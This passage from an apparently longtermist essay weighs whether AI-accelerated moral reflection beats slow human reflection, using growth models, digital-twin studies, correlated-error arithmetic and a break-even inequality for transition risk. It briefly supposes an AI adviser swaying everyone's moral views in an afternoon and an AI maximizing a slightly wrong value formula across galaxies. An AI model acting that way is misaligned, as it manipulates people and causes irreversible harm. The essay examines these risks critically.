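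*For A Deep Reflection* cites their paper in support of its claim that AI-assisted thought might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. The essay gives no calculation, but the paper's assumptions allow a rough one. Suppose that AI effort starts level with that of a fixed number of human thinkers, then multiplies by *g* each year, and that progress depends on effort to the power 0.75. The AI would match *Y* years of human work after

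*t* = ln(1 + *kY*)/*k*, where *k* = 0.75 ln *g*

| Human reflection replaced | AI effort grows 5-fold a year | AI effort grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 5.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 years | 7.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000,000 years | 11.6 years | 6.1 years |

*For A Deep Reflection* claims that, under the model, much longer reflections take only slightly more calendar time, because most of the thinking happens in the final months of exponential growth.

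These results depend heavily on how well moral philosophy divides into parallel tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more pessimistic model, suggested by Trammell, in which researchers do the separable tasks first and each further increase in their numbers helps less. Under this model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, compared with about 180,000 times under the main assumption. At that rate, a 10,000-year reflection would still take about 760 years.

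Faster individual minds would help with the steps that people cannot divide among themselves. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A system that just met this standard would cut a 10,000-year reflection to 1,000 years.

AI might also need fewer subjective years than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Bostrom's suggestion that philosophy has moved slowly because the human brain is poorly suited to it, so that even the most celebrated philosophers can barely do it. A better-suited mind might do in a century what would take humans ten thousand years. But nobody knows how many fewer years it would need, or how to tell when it had thought for long enough.

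One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* expected no speedup, arguing that AI combines existing ideas well but is poor at creative thinking, so humans would still have to do the hard part. The recent proofs are strong evidence against this view in mathematics, but weaker evidence against it in ethics, where it is much harder to tell whether an original idea is right.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025, the horizon was about an hour, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put its doubling time at roughly seven months. At that rate, the horizon would take about 14 years to reach 10,000 working years.

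Reaching that point would not mean that AI could complete 10,000 years of moral philosophy. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that people can usually check. A programmer can use a model that fails half the time by discarding the failures, but a philosopher might not know which conclusions to discard. The measure also compares AI with people who have done the same task, and nobody has completed a 10,000-year reflection.

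### What stays slow

Some parts of a reflection may have to happen at ordinary speed. If they take *U* years, the sum becomes

*T* = *B* + *U* + (*Y* − *U*)/*s*

If 1 percent of a 10,000-year reflection could not speed up, the whole would take at least a century, however fast the rest went.

Experiments in the world are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation much more than drug development, which has to wait for human trials. Moral philosophy looks more like mathematics, but it also depends on facts about how people live. If a community tries a new way of raising children, it will take decades to learn how those children fare as adults. A simulation could replace the experiment only if scientists already understood people well enough to trust its results.

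People also learn what they value from experience. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives the example of a high-school student who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and discovers in the first month of work that they hate it. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could go through those years in less than four days, if the simulated hospital were realistic enough.

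Ord's optimism rests on three thousand years of moral progress, or about 100 generations. Some of that progress probably happened because children grew up with new ideas while people attached to the old ones died. Emulated societies could in principle have generations too, and at 1,000 times normal speed a 30-year generation would pass in 11 days. But programmers would have to simulate the growth of a child's brain, which is harder than copying an adult's. Among biological people, a cure for ageing would slow the turnover of generations.

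Public acceptance may take longest, because people can agree with an argument long before they act on it. British campaigners formed a society against the slave trade in 1787, but Parliament did not vote to abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, because people and institutions would not speed up with it. In ten calendar years at a speedup of 1,000, emulated philosophers would go through 10,000 years of history that everyone else had missed, roughly the time between early farmers and people today. The public would have to take their conclusions on trust or spend a long time catching up.

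These delays are still short compared with the longest proposed reflections. If acceptance took three generations, or 90 years, a fast reflection would save about 99 percent of a 10,000-year wait but very little of a 100-year one.

### The risk of building the machines

Building the machines may also carry a transition risk, which is why Ord wants the reflection to happen before superintelligence. All three fast routes tend to depend on very capable AI. Delegation uses it directly, prediction requires an AI that understands human minds extremely well, and emulation is probably decades away unless AI does most of the research.

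Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. If the background hazard were one in a million per year, a civilization could wait about 105,000 years before its total background risk reached 10 percent. If the hazard were one in six per century, it could wait 58 years. A civilization therefore has good reason not to build superintelligence now if it is secure, but might prefer to if it is in constant danger.

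The full 10 percent counts against the fast route only if the patient society would never build superintelligence. If that society would eventually build a version with a 1 percent risk, the fast route adds about nine percentage points of risk. If others were going to build superintelligence soon anyway, using it for moral reflection would add almost nothing to the transition risk. Ord's argument therefore depends on whether governments could hold the technology back.

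A patient society might try to develop emulation without superintelligence. On Schons's dates, this would take about 20 to 75 years. At a hazard of one in a million per year, the wait would add less than 0.01 percent to the risk. But developers elsewhere would have to stop work on more capable AI in the meantime. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the chance that world politics would permit such a moratorium at 10 percent, even if emulations proved useful. The memo assesses emulation as a way to make the arrival of AI safer and sets aside its use in a long reflection, but a patient society would need much the same moratorium.

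*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation research is likely to do great harm, even though a finished emulation would in a sense be an AI with mostly human values. One possible harm is that discoveries about the brain could help developers build other kinds of AI sooner. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

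Fast thinking could also make each year more dangerous. AI that could do a thousand years of philosophy in a few years could probably design new weapons and starships in the same period. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the last century had happened ten times faster, it would have had more than one nuclear close call a year. They also expect races to claim resources in space, and argue that some decisions would have to be made before superintelligence could help with them. So even a reflection that finished within a decade could be too late.

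Ord's narrower tools would save some time at less risk. If they doubled the pace of moral inquiry, a 10,000-year reflection would take 5,000 years. At ten times the pace it would take 1,000 years, and superintelligence could then save at most another 1,000 years.

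## Errors that a fast reflection can introduce

A fast reflection could save thousands of years and still do harm by ending with worse values. The shortcut error measures that harm as the difference between two expected losses, each a share of all attainable value:

shortcut error = loss from moral mistakes after a fast reflection − loss from moral mistakes after a slow one

A slow reflection would also lead to mistakes, so the shortcut error includes only the additional value that a fast one would lose. If the slow reflection would lose 30 percent of attainable value and the fast one 32 percent, the shortcut error is two percentage points. If totalism is false but both reflections would lead humanity to accept it and fill the galaxies with barely happy minds, that enormous mistake would add nothing to the shortcut error, because waiting would not have prevented it.

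If a fast reflection and a long one reach different conclusions, the long one may be wrong. AI might help people notice a mistake that ten thousand years of unaided debate would miss, and a long pause can itself corrupt judgment, for example through stagnation.

### Copies that differ from the original

When emulated people do the reflecting, a flaw in the emulation can distort the values they arrive at. Suppose an emulation has all of a woman's memories, but repetition strengthens its neural connections slightly too much. It might pass for her in conversation, yet after a thousand subjective years of debate it might believe whatever it had heard most often.

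Nobody has emulated a person yet, so the nearest evidence comes from digital twins. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a digital twin has to use one person's real answers to answer new questions as that person would. Most twins are language models that read a long record of what someone has said and imitate them.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. A language model then predicted answers that it had not been given. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

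The 2024 version of the study reported that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adding survey answers to the interviews. The new results on the same survey are:

| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
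|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts alone | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with extra training on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation that used interviews and surveys predicted participants' answers 92 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced them. That score overstates how faithfully the simulation copies a person, because always giving the most common answer scores 75 percent on the same scale and requires no knowledge of the individual. The simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

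The simulation did much worse at predicting what people do. In the economic games, players decided how much money to share, whether to trust a stranger and whether to contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation's predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the group average for everyone was off by 0.28, and participants' own repeat choices differed by 0.21. The simulated players also came closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money, and giving the model more information about each person did not help. Generosity and trust are a large part of morality, so this failure is more worrying for a simulated reflection than a few wrong answers about politics.

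*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) separately tested twins on less familiar questions, in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes ranging from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. Each twin had one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and its human's answer averaged only 0.20. Accuracy was 74.8 percent, against 73.4 percent for the same model with no information about the person. The twins did worse on political topics and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, which is discouraging for simulating moral debates.

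Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from their different questions. As Park and colleagues point out, survey answers may predict other survey answers well because the two are alike. Peng and colleagues asked people to respond to new material. Their main results came from an older model, GPT-4.1, but newer ones they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that many models answered personality questionnaires much like an average person. The models' average error could be low even when they had captured little about the individual, because most people are fairly near the average.

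### From survey answers to considered views

These studies show that a model can learn a good deal about where a person's reflection would start, but they provide much less evidence about where it would end. A perfect digital twin of Aristotle would have defended slavery, even when retested two weeks later. To act on Aristotle's considered view, an AI would have to predict how his views would change, and no data exist on how anyone's views change over thousands of years of argument.

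The five experiments in Park and colleagues' study come closer to this problem, because they tested how people respond when a situation changes. One tested how much people's blame depends on whether they think someone meant to cause harm. The best-informed simulations ranked the five effects almost correctly but exaggerated their size by a median factor of 4.9. Part of the exaggeration arose because effect size is measured relative to the variation between people, and the simulated people varied too little. Still, a simulated debater that overreacts to each new argument could end up far from where the real person would, even if every step went in the right direction.

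Models may also do well on famous experiments because they have read about them. Many people show a default effect, meaning they stick with whatever option is already selected. The twins in the study by Peng and colleagues showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. The later stages of a long reflection would consist almost entirely of new cases, with no published results for models to imitate.

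Even a perfect forecast of moral opinion would not show that the opinion is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a model of people's moral judgments that its developers presented as a future source of moral judgment. The data came from a narrow group of people, and critics objected to treating a description of that group's views as a guide to what anyone should do. The survey also reports that language models' moral judgments change with the language of the question. If a simulated reflection reached different conclusions in English and Hindi, at least one would probably be an artefact of the model.

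A better test would check whether a model can predict how real people change their minds. Researchers could interview volunteers before a year-long course in ethics, have the model forecast each person's views at the end, and check the forecasts. Failure would be strong evidence that the model could not forecast a millennium of reflection, though success would not prove that it could.

### Missing experience and other people

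People's moral intuitions come mostly from situations that they or their societies have lived through. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares judging very unfamiliar situations to extending a trend line far beyond the data. Someone might decide that only happiness matters and send out machines to convert the universe into whatever matter produces the most happiness. If this was not what they wanted, they could not find out, because the machines would have converted them too.

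Experience matters partly because people value things in several ways. Another commenter distinguishes wanting something beforehand, enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may want to close a door ten times without enjoying it. Some meditators report blissful states that they feel no urge to return to. A simulated person who reads about a way of life and scores it can miss these differences, whereas someone who lives that way for years will probably notice them. Emulated people could in principle live through the same years, but predictions and purely verbal AI reasoning would not include that experience.

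A reflection can also go wrong if it leaves out the people who would have objected. The commenter who drew the comparison with trend lines thinks that much of history's moral progress came from ideas spreading through a large network of people who could see one another's mistakes. Opponents of slavery, for instance, could learn from people who had escaped it. A fast reflection with a hundred emulated philosophers would draw on a much narrower range of lives. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a simulated society might represent poor people and political radicals least accurately, even if it included everyone.

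### The order of the arguments

The conclusion of a reflection may depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. Suppose one philosopher first hears that adding a happy person to the world makes it better, and adopts totalism. She later learns that totalism implies an enormous population of barely happy people is better than a smaller population of very happy ones, and accepts this as a surprising discovery. A colleague hears about the enormous population first and finds it repugnant. When he later hears the case for totalism, he concludes that it must contain a mistake. Both know the same facts and arguments, and neither has made a logical error, but they would build very different futures.

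Two philosophers who disagree would not necessarily come to agree if they had more information. Each new argument changes how a person hears the next one, and even with perfect memories, the philosophers would not know how much weight to give an intuition against an elegant principle. They could choose the method they would approve of after careful reflection, but that choice would depend on how they reflected. A bad method can easily pass this test, just as someone brainwashed by a cult will usually say that the cult showed them the truth.

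Slow reflections also depend on the order in which people encounter ideas. If Europe had read Confucius before Aristotle, its moral philosophy might have developed differently. Path dependence therefore adds to the shortcut error only if a fast reflection tends to follow worse paths or explores fewer of them. A fast reflection might have an advantage, because it can repeat the same thousand years with the books in a different order. A conclusion reached in every order would deserve more confidence than one reached in a single history. If the runs disagreed, someone would have to choose among them, and that choice could be wrong.

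Whether a fast reflection is in error when it reaches a different conclusion from a slow one also depends on what moral truth is. If there is one correct answer, at most one of two conflicting conclusions can be right. But one commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that people have "true values" covering every situation. On this view, people partly construct their values as they face new situations, and can reasonably do so in more than one way. Another commenter thinks several conclusions are legitimate, but that a good process should at least reject slavery and keep people out of cults. If so, a fast reflection can differ from a slow one in many respects without being wrong, and is in error only when it reaches a conclusion that a careful person would rule out.

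### Blind spots that copies share

A million copies of one philosopher can check a million arguments, but they will tend to overlook the same mistakes. The effect is easy to see if they are estimating a number, such as the threshold of welfare in a critical-level view. Let each thinker's error have variance *σ*², and let the correlation between any two thinkers' errors be *ρ*. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of

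*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

A million thinkers would reduce the variance a million-fold if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.2, they would do no better than five independent thinkers, and at 0.5 no better than two.

Digital twins seem to think too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured. In the study by Park and colleagues, the best-informed simulations restored much of the missing variety, but their opinions still followed their politics too closely. The correlation between an attitude and political ideology averaged 0.38 in the simulations and 0.26 among real people. A simulated parliament would therefore contain too few people with unusual mixtures of views, such as a conservative who opposes factory farming, and these may be the people who notice what both sides have missed.

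Language models can also have trouble finding their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which models struggled to correct errors unless someone told them which answers were wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in ethics there is still nobody who can supply the right answers. If a few AI systems did most of society's moral thinking, even people who took no part in the reflection might come to share the systems' blind spots.

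Humans also share blind spots, because they evolved together and read many of the same books. If the correlation between the errors of any two people were 0.05, ten billion people would be equivalent to about 20 independent thinkers. Replacing them with copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce this to five. But AI might reason differently enough from humans to catch mistakes that all humans make, so a mixed group could do better than either humans or AI alone.

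### Optimizing for a slightly wrong goal

Even a small mistake in a reflection's conclusion can become serious when a powerful AI acts on it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize for it. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* applies this to reflection, because the output of any procedure is only a stand-in for what people care about. The stand-in may match their values in ordinary cases but differ from them in extreme ones.

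Suppose a reflection gives pleasure a high score and friendship a score that is somewhat too low. A government that used these scores to choose between a hospital and a car park would make good decisions. An AI that used them to design a galaxy might fill it with minds that feel intense pleasure but never meet anyone. The same small mistake causes much more harm when the AI uses the scores because it can search a far wider range of possibilities, including those where the scores are most misleading.

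A slow reflection lets people act on provisional views, see some of the results and revise the formula before they apply it everywhere. A fast reflection skips those trials if it goes straight from forming a theory to applying it across galaxies. Slowness alone offers no protection if the reflection still ends with an AI maximizing a formula. The commenter suggests starting with changes that almost nobody considers wrong, such as ending poverty. The commenter also considers a ban on straying too far from the values of 2026, but notes that earlier civilizations with such a rule might have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

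### Persuasion by AI advisers

People who reflect with an AI's help may end up with the AI's opinions. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports an experiment with two trolley dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. Participants gave their judgment and then read a counterargument from a language model. About 32 percent reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma, and about 37 percent in the footbridge dilemma.

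The experiment had no group that read counterarguments from a human, so it can't show that AI was especially persuasive. We also can't tell from these percentages whether the participants had made a mistake, since some may have heard a good argument for the first time. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also raises the possibility that people say what seems expected of them and privately keep their old view. It notes that researchers knew little about whether such changes last for weeks or affect real decisions.

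The shortcut error depends on whether people change their minds for good reasons. If an adviser could have persuaded someone of the opposite view just as easily, the person's agreement is weak evidence that the adviser is right. A fast reflection could test this by giving copies of the same person advisers who argue for opposite conclusions. But many values that people are glad to have would fail the test, including love for their families, since most people would have loved a different family just as much if they had grown up in it.

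If a fast reflection uses the same AI adviser throughout, one persuasive mistake could affect every participant before anyone has had time to disagree. Human philosophers can also talk people into terrible ideas, as the history of political ideologies shows. But a bad argument among humans usually spreads over years or decades, while critics work on replies and neighbouring societies watch the results. An AI adviser could make the same argument to everyone in an afternoon and adjust it to each listener.

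### Stopping too early

It is hard to know when a moral reflection has finished. Agreement might mean the participants have found the truth, or only that the arguments they have heard so far support the same view. They might settle on a theory after 500 subjective years, even though the decisive objection to it depends on an idea that nobody would think of until year 3,000.

People might stop a fast reflection too early. At a speedup of 1,000, 500 subjective years would take only six calendar months, but people might feel that they had been patient because the answer had taken "500 years". Another 2,500 subjective years would take two and a half calendar years, so stopping early would save very little time. On a slow route, new generations would have centuries to re-examine the same answer.

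*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes one way a future could lose most of its value. The first generation able to lock in its existing values might do so, even if deep reflection would have led somewhere very different. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill similarly argued against aiming for any specific utopia, because fixing today's best guesses forever could make mistakes permanent before anyone has noticed them.

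### Whether more thinking fixes human flaws

Most of these errors involve too little thought or the wrong kind of thought, but Dai's objection in *The Long (Self-)Correction* concerns the people who do the thinking. Dai lists poor philosophical and strategic skill, overconfidence, gullibility and the desire for power and status, along with four other flaws. People have no workable moral framework, because theories based on consequences, duties and virtues all have serious problems. Morality in practice is a kind of status game, and most communities give little status to careful philosophy. People also don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix these problems even in principle. And they don't see how deep the flaws go or how they interact, so they trust partial solutions too much.

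Dai chose flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or higher intelligence, so an AI that faithfully helps people think, or thinks for them, would not be enough to fix them. A perfect emulation would reproduce all of these flaws, and in a reflection that ran a thousand times faster, they could cause trouble a thousand times as often in calendar time.

Some replies dispute the list. One commenter thinks that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which Dai cites as evidence of overconfidence, had more to do with fraud and bad incentives, and that calling humans in general badly calibrated is misleading because philosophical competence varies a lot between people. Ord regards the list as a guide to the abilities people would need to improve during a long reflection. He would also use the time to learn what is physically possible and what trade-offs the different routes involve.

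AI might also improve judgment. A program has no reputation to protect when it points out a contradiction. It can also make the best case for an unpopular view or record how often someone's confident predictions were wrong. The same interview with Wiblin discusses how useful ChatGPT already is for analytic philosophy. This kind of help could quite quickly improve people's philosophy and reduce their overconfidence. It would do less to reduce the desire for power, because someone who wants power can use good advice to get it.

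These flaws affect slow reflection too, so they count against fast reflection only if calendar time fixes them. Dai is hopeful because humanity has, somewhat mysteriously, made progress on them over very long periods. If the progress came from better arguments building on earlier ones, fast minds could probably repeat it. If it came from children growing up among different people and institutions, a fast reflection would need to simulate whole societies. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives a third explanation, that technology made decency easier. Machines replaced much of the work that slaves had done, while most people still pay for cruelty to animals. In that case, neither slow nor fast reflection would gain much from thought alone.

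### Mathematics has a checker and ethics does not

Many of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are in a formal language, so a computer can check them line by line. The computer starts from the stated assumptions, confirms that each step follows by a permitted rule, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a proof even if they could not have followed the reasoning of the AI that wrote it.

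Without an independent check, moral philosophers who generated 1,000 arguments would have to choose by how convincing each one seemed. The more arguments they generated, the more likely they would be to select one that was exceptionally persuasive but wrong.

A computer can check some of the logic in ethics, such as a proof that a set of attractive principles about population leads to a contradiction. It can't determine which principle to give up, which is usually what philosophers disagree about. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, so developers could not simply grade the AIs' answers against their own.

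In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a commenter compares reflection to factoring a very large number into primes. Someone might find the factors 2 and 7, search for another century without success, and conclude that the rest is prime. A hint could then reveal another factor, which anyone could confirm by division. A good reflection might miss an equally important moral fact, but no simple calculation could confirm a hint about it. Another participant replied that the comparison fails if ethics depends on what people would endorse, because the right values would then be whatever a suitable process produces, while a number's factors don't depend on how people find them. On either view, nobody can quickly test whether a fast reflection has succeeded.

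### How much value a moral error loses

The expected loss from a fast reflection depends on how likely it is to introduce a mistake and how much value that mistake would destroy. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single mistake could easily lose most of the value of an otherwise wonderful future. They measure value as a share of the best future humanity could realistically achieve, with extinction at zero. On this scale, a future worth half as much as the best one is as good as an even chance of the best future or extinction.

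"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily at any one time, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Even this future might contain a moral catastrophe that its inhabitants never noticed. If value grows with population, a society that stayed in one solar system could miss nearly all the value it might have achieved by settling the galaxy. A civilization devoted to friendship and learning would waste most of its resources if pleasure is all that matters, but if friendship and learning matter too, a universe full of blissful machines might be almost worthless.

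These examples suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. In a toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value of each is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034.

Small errors compound quickly in such a model. Suppose a slow reflection would reach 0.9 on each of five factors, which multiply to a total of 0.59. If a fast reflection reached 0.85 on each, the total would be 0.44, and the shortcut error would be about 15 percentage points. But if the other factors are low, even a large error on one factor lowers the total only slightly. When four factors are at 0.5, reducing the fifth from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the total by less than three percentage points.

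The toy model assumes that the factors are independent and that the whole civilization makes the same choice on each. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect intermediate losses. Different groups might control different parts of space, so a mistake by a group with a tenth of the resources would usually lose at most about a tenth of the value. The article also describes a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction but make civilization 5 percent less valuable forever. Accepting it would be a bad trade because the loss is about five times the gain. A moral error can therefore be small enough for the survivors to overlook and still do more harm than a serious risk to their survival.

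The loss from missing the best use of resources depends on how much better it is than the others. If it were a thousand times better than the typical use, missing it would lose about 99.9 percent of the value. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers evidence about human happiness but does not settle how much better the best use is. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than the rest. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure might behave the same way.

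An upper limit on value makes many mistakes less serious, but *Beyond Existential Risk* finds it implausible that badness also has a limit. A universe in which ten times as many beings suffer seems about ten times as bad. A reflection that underestimated suffering could therefore produce a future worse than extinction, losing more than 100 percent of the attainable value. This possibility deserves extra weight even if it is unlikely, because success elsewhere, however great, might not make up for it.

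### Harm to simulated people

A fast reflection could also wrong the people simulated in it, whatever conclusion it reached. According to Peng and colleagues, researchers see an advantage in replacing human subjects with language models because the models can simulate harmful situations without ethical risk. That is reasonable if a twin only produces text and feels nothing, but an emulation detailed enough to think like a person might also suffer like one.

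The surest way to learn whether a life of poverty or grief changes what someone values is to have a simulated copy of them live that life, but the copy might suffer. A cruder simulation might avoid the suffering but get the answer wrong. Predicting the result without reproducing the experience could avoid both problems, but nobody knows how much detail a prediction can include before it creates a person.

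If emulations carried out MacAskill's debate of 100 trillion person-years, they would live as many years as a trillion people who each reached 100, about ten times as many people as have ever been born. If one in a hundred of those years were miserable, the reflection would include a trillion years of misery. Biological people would suffer during a slow reflection too, but most of them would have existed for other reasons. The designers of a simulation would create people to learn from them, and would control nearly everything about their lives.

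Moorhouse and MacAskill note that ending the simulation might kill the digital beings in it, which would be another problem if death is bad in itself. A reflection that started a million copies for an hour's work and then deleted them could cause a million deaths. On some critical-level views, even happy lives can make the world worse if they are short enough. Saving the copies with a promise to run them again later might avoid this, but only if someone kept the promise. The copies might also refuse to take part, and the person who agreed to the scan could not really consent for them.

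For a total utilitarian, these harms are tiny beside the whole future. A trillion lives are one part in 10³⁴ of the 10⁴⁶ lives that the supercluster might support. Someone who thinks it wrong to use people merely as a means would not accept that comparison, and might rule out some simulations however much time they saved. The treatment of the copies could also affect the conclusion, because a society used to creating and deleting minds for their advice might find it harder to decide that digital beings have rights.

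## How much error the saved time can justify

If the only loss from waiting is unused resources, saving 10,000 years preserves about one part in a million of the future's value. A fast reflection that lost 0.01 percent of the future's value through moral mistakes would then lose about 100 times as much as it saved. If the years of waiting are dangerous, a much larger error can be worth accepting. How large depends mostly on the background hazard, *h*, and on how much of it a fast reflection would end.

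### The break-even inequality

The formula below is an illustration made for this comparison, not a published result. Suppose a slow reflection would take *T* calendar years and a fast one *t*. A civilization survives *T* years with probability exp(−*hT*). After *T* years, it can still use a share exp(−*wT*) of the resources it could have used at the start. Waiting *T* years therefore multiplies the expected value of the future by exp(−(*h* + *w*)*T*).

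The fast route loses less to waiting, but has two costs of its own. Building the machines carries an extra transition risk, *r*, and the conclusions carry a shortcut error, *e*. The fast route comes out ahead when

(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*) > exp(−(*h* + *w*)(*T* − *t*))

When all the quantities are small, this is nearly the same as

*r* + *e* < (*h* + *w*)(*T* − *t*)

The fast reflection is worthwhile only if the combined loss from its extra risk and error is smaller than the yearly loss from waiting multiplied by the number of years saved. The table gives the upper limit on this combined loss, using a waste rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

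| Yearly hazard | 1,000 years saved | 10,000 years saved | 1,000,000 years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (waste only) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0018 (one in six per century) | 84% | over 99.9999% | practically everything |

The physical estimates of *w* are two to three times higher than 10⁻¹⁰, which would noticeably change only the top row.

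If emulated philosophers could finish a 10,000-year reflection in 40 years, including 30 years to build the machines, they would save 9,960 years. At a hazard of one in a million per year, that saving would justify a combined loss of just under 1 percent. A transition risk of 0.3 percent and a shortcut error of 0.5 percent would be acceptable, since they total about 0.8 percent, but a shortcut error of 2 percent would be too high even if the machines were perfectly safe.

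The same formula gives the hazard needed to justify a given error. Accepting a 10 percent error to save 10,000 years would require a hazard of about 0.1 percent per century, while saving 1,000 years would require about 1 percent. For an error that lost half of all value, the hazards would be about 0.7 and 7 percent per century, respectively. Ord's estimate for the coming century, one in six, is higher than all of these.

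### Why avoided waste justifies so little

Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years provides a check on the top row. It implies that saving 10 million years justifies a permanent loss of less than 1 percent, which is consistent with the 0.1 percent that the inequality allows at a waste rate of 10⁻¹⁰. The EA Forum article on astronomical waste makes a similar comparison for a single decade, in which waste might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

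A longer future weakens the case for saving time, because it increases the damage from a permanent moral error but not the value of saving 10,000 years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord finds that the value of an "advancement", his term for a change that brings all later progress forward, does not grow with the length of humanity's future. The exception is a future in which value grows exponentially until the end, which Ord thinks is unlikely over very long periods.

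Even this small benefit depends on what ends the settled future. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) distinguishes an end caused by outside events, such as the sun burning out, from one caused by a civilization's own development, such as the discovery of a fatal technology. If changes in stars and galaxies end the settled period at a fixed date, starting earlier makes it longer. But suppose settlers would always invent something fatal 50,000 years after leaving Earth. Finishing the reflection 10,000 years sooner would then bring the disaster forward by 10,000 years. The settled period would be no longer, and humanity would have lost 10,000 years of ordinary life before settlement.

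The case for speed therefore depends almost entirely on hazard, which even in the table's second row causes a hundred times as much loss as waste does.

### Which dangers would end

The inequality assumes that the hazard ends when the reflection ends. Settlement would end the danger from asteroids, but settlers could carry dangerous ideas, hostile AI or a universal dictatorship with them.

If a hazard of one in a million per year continued forever, the saved time would still be worth about 1 percent, this time because the settled civilization would last only a million years on average, and a head start of 10,000 years is 1 percent of that. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* observes that at this rate, which is 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. For a total utilitarian, nearly all the expected value therefore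 lies in the possibility that the danger eventually ends, and if it ends on a fixed date, it gives no reason to hurry.

The bottom row of the table skips the first phase of Ord's plan. A fairer comparison would give the patient society time to make itself safe. Suppose this takes a century, during which the total hazard is one in six, and that the society then reflects for 10,000 years at a hazard of one in a million per year. Its chance of surviving is 82.5 percent. A civilization that finished a fast reflection in 40 years, and ended the danger by doing so, would have a 93 percent chance before counting any transition risk. The saved time would therefore justify a combined loss of up to 11 percent from transition risk and shortcut error. If the transition risk were 10 percent, the shortcut error could be at most 1.4 percent.

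About ten of those 11 percentage points come from reaching safety 60 years sooner, and the 10,000 years of reflection account for only one. If the machines could end the danger without deciding any question about values, the civilization could gain the ten points and still reflect slowly.

If the hazard keeps falling, there is a limit to the error that saved time can justify, however much time is saved. On the schedule in *The Precipice*, where risk drops by a tenth each century, a society that began to reflect after the first thousand years would face a total risk of only 3.4 percent from then on. Apart from a little waste, a fast reflection could not justify a combined loss of more than 3.4 percent, even if it saved a million years.

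### How much transition risk to count

In the inequality, *r* should include only the transition risk that a society would avoid by being patient. If rivals will build superintelligence soon anyway, *r* is close to zero.

The patient society might even run the larger risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists several ways a pause could go wrong, one of which is that hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development is on hold. AI could then advance explosively when the pause ended, leaving people less time to adapt. In that case *r* would be negative, which would favour speed.

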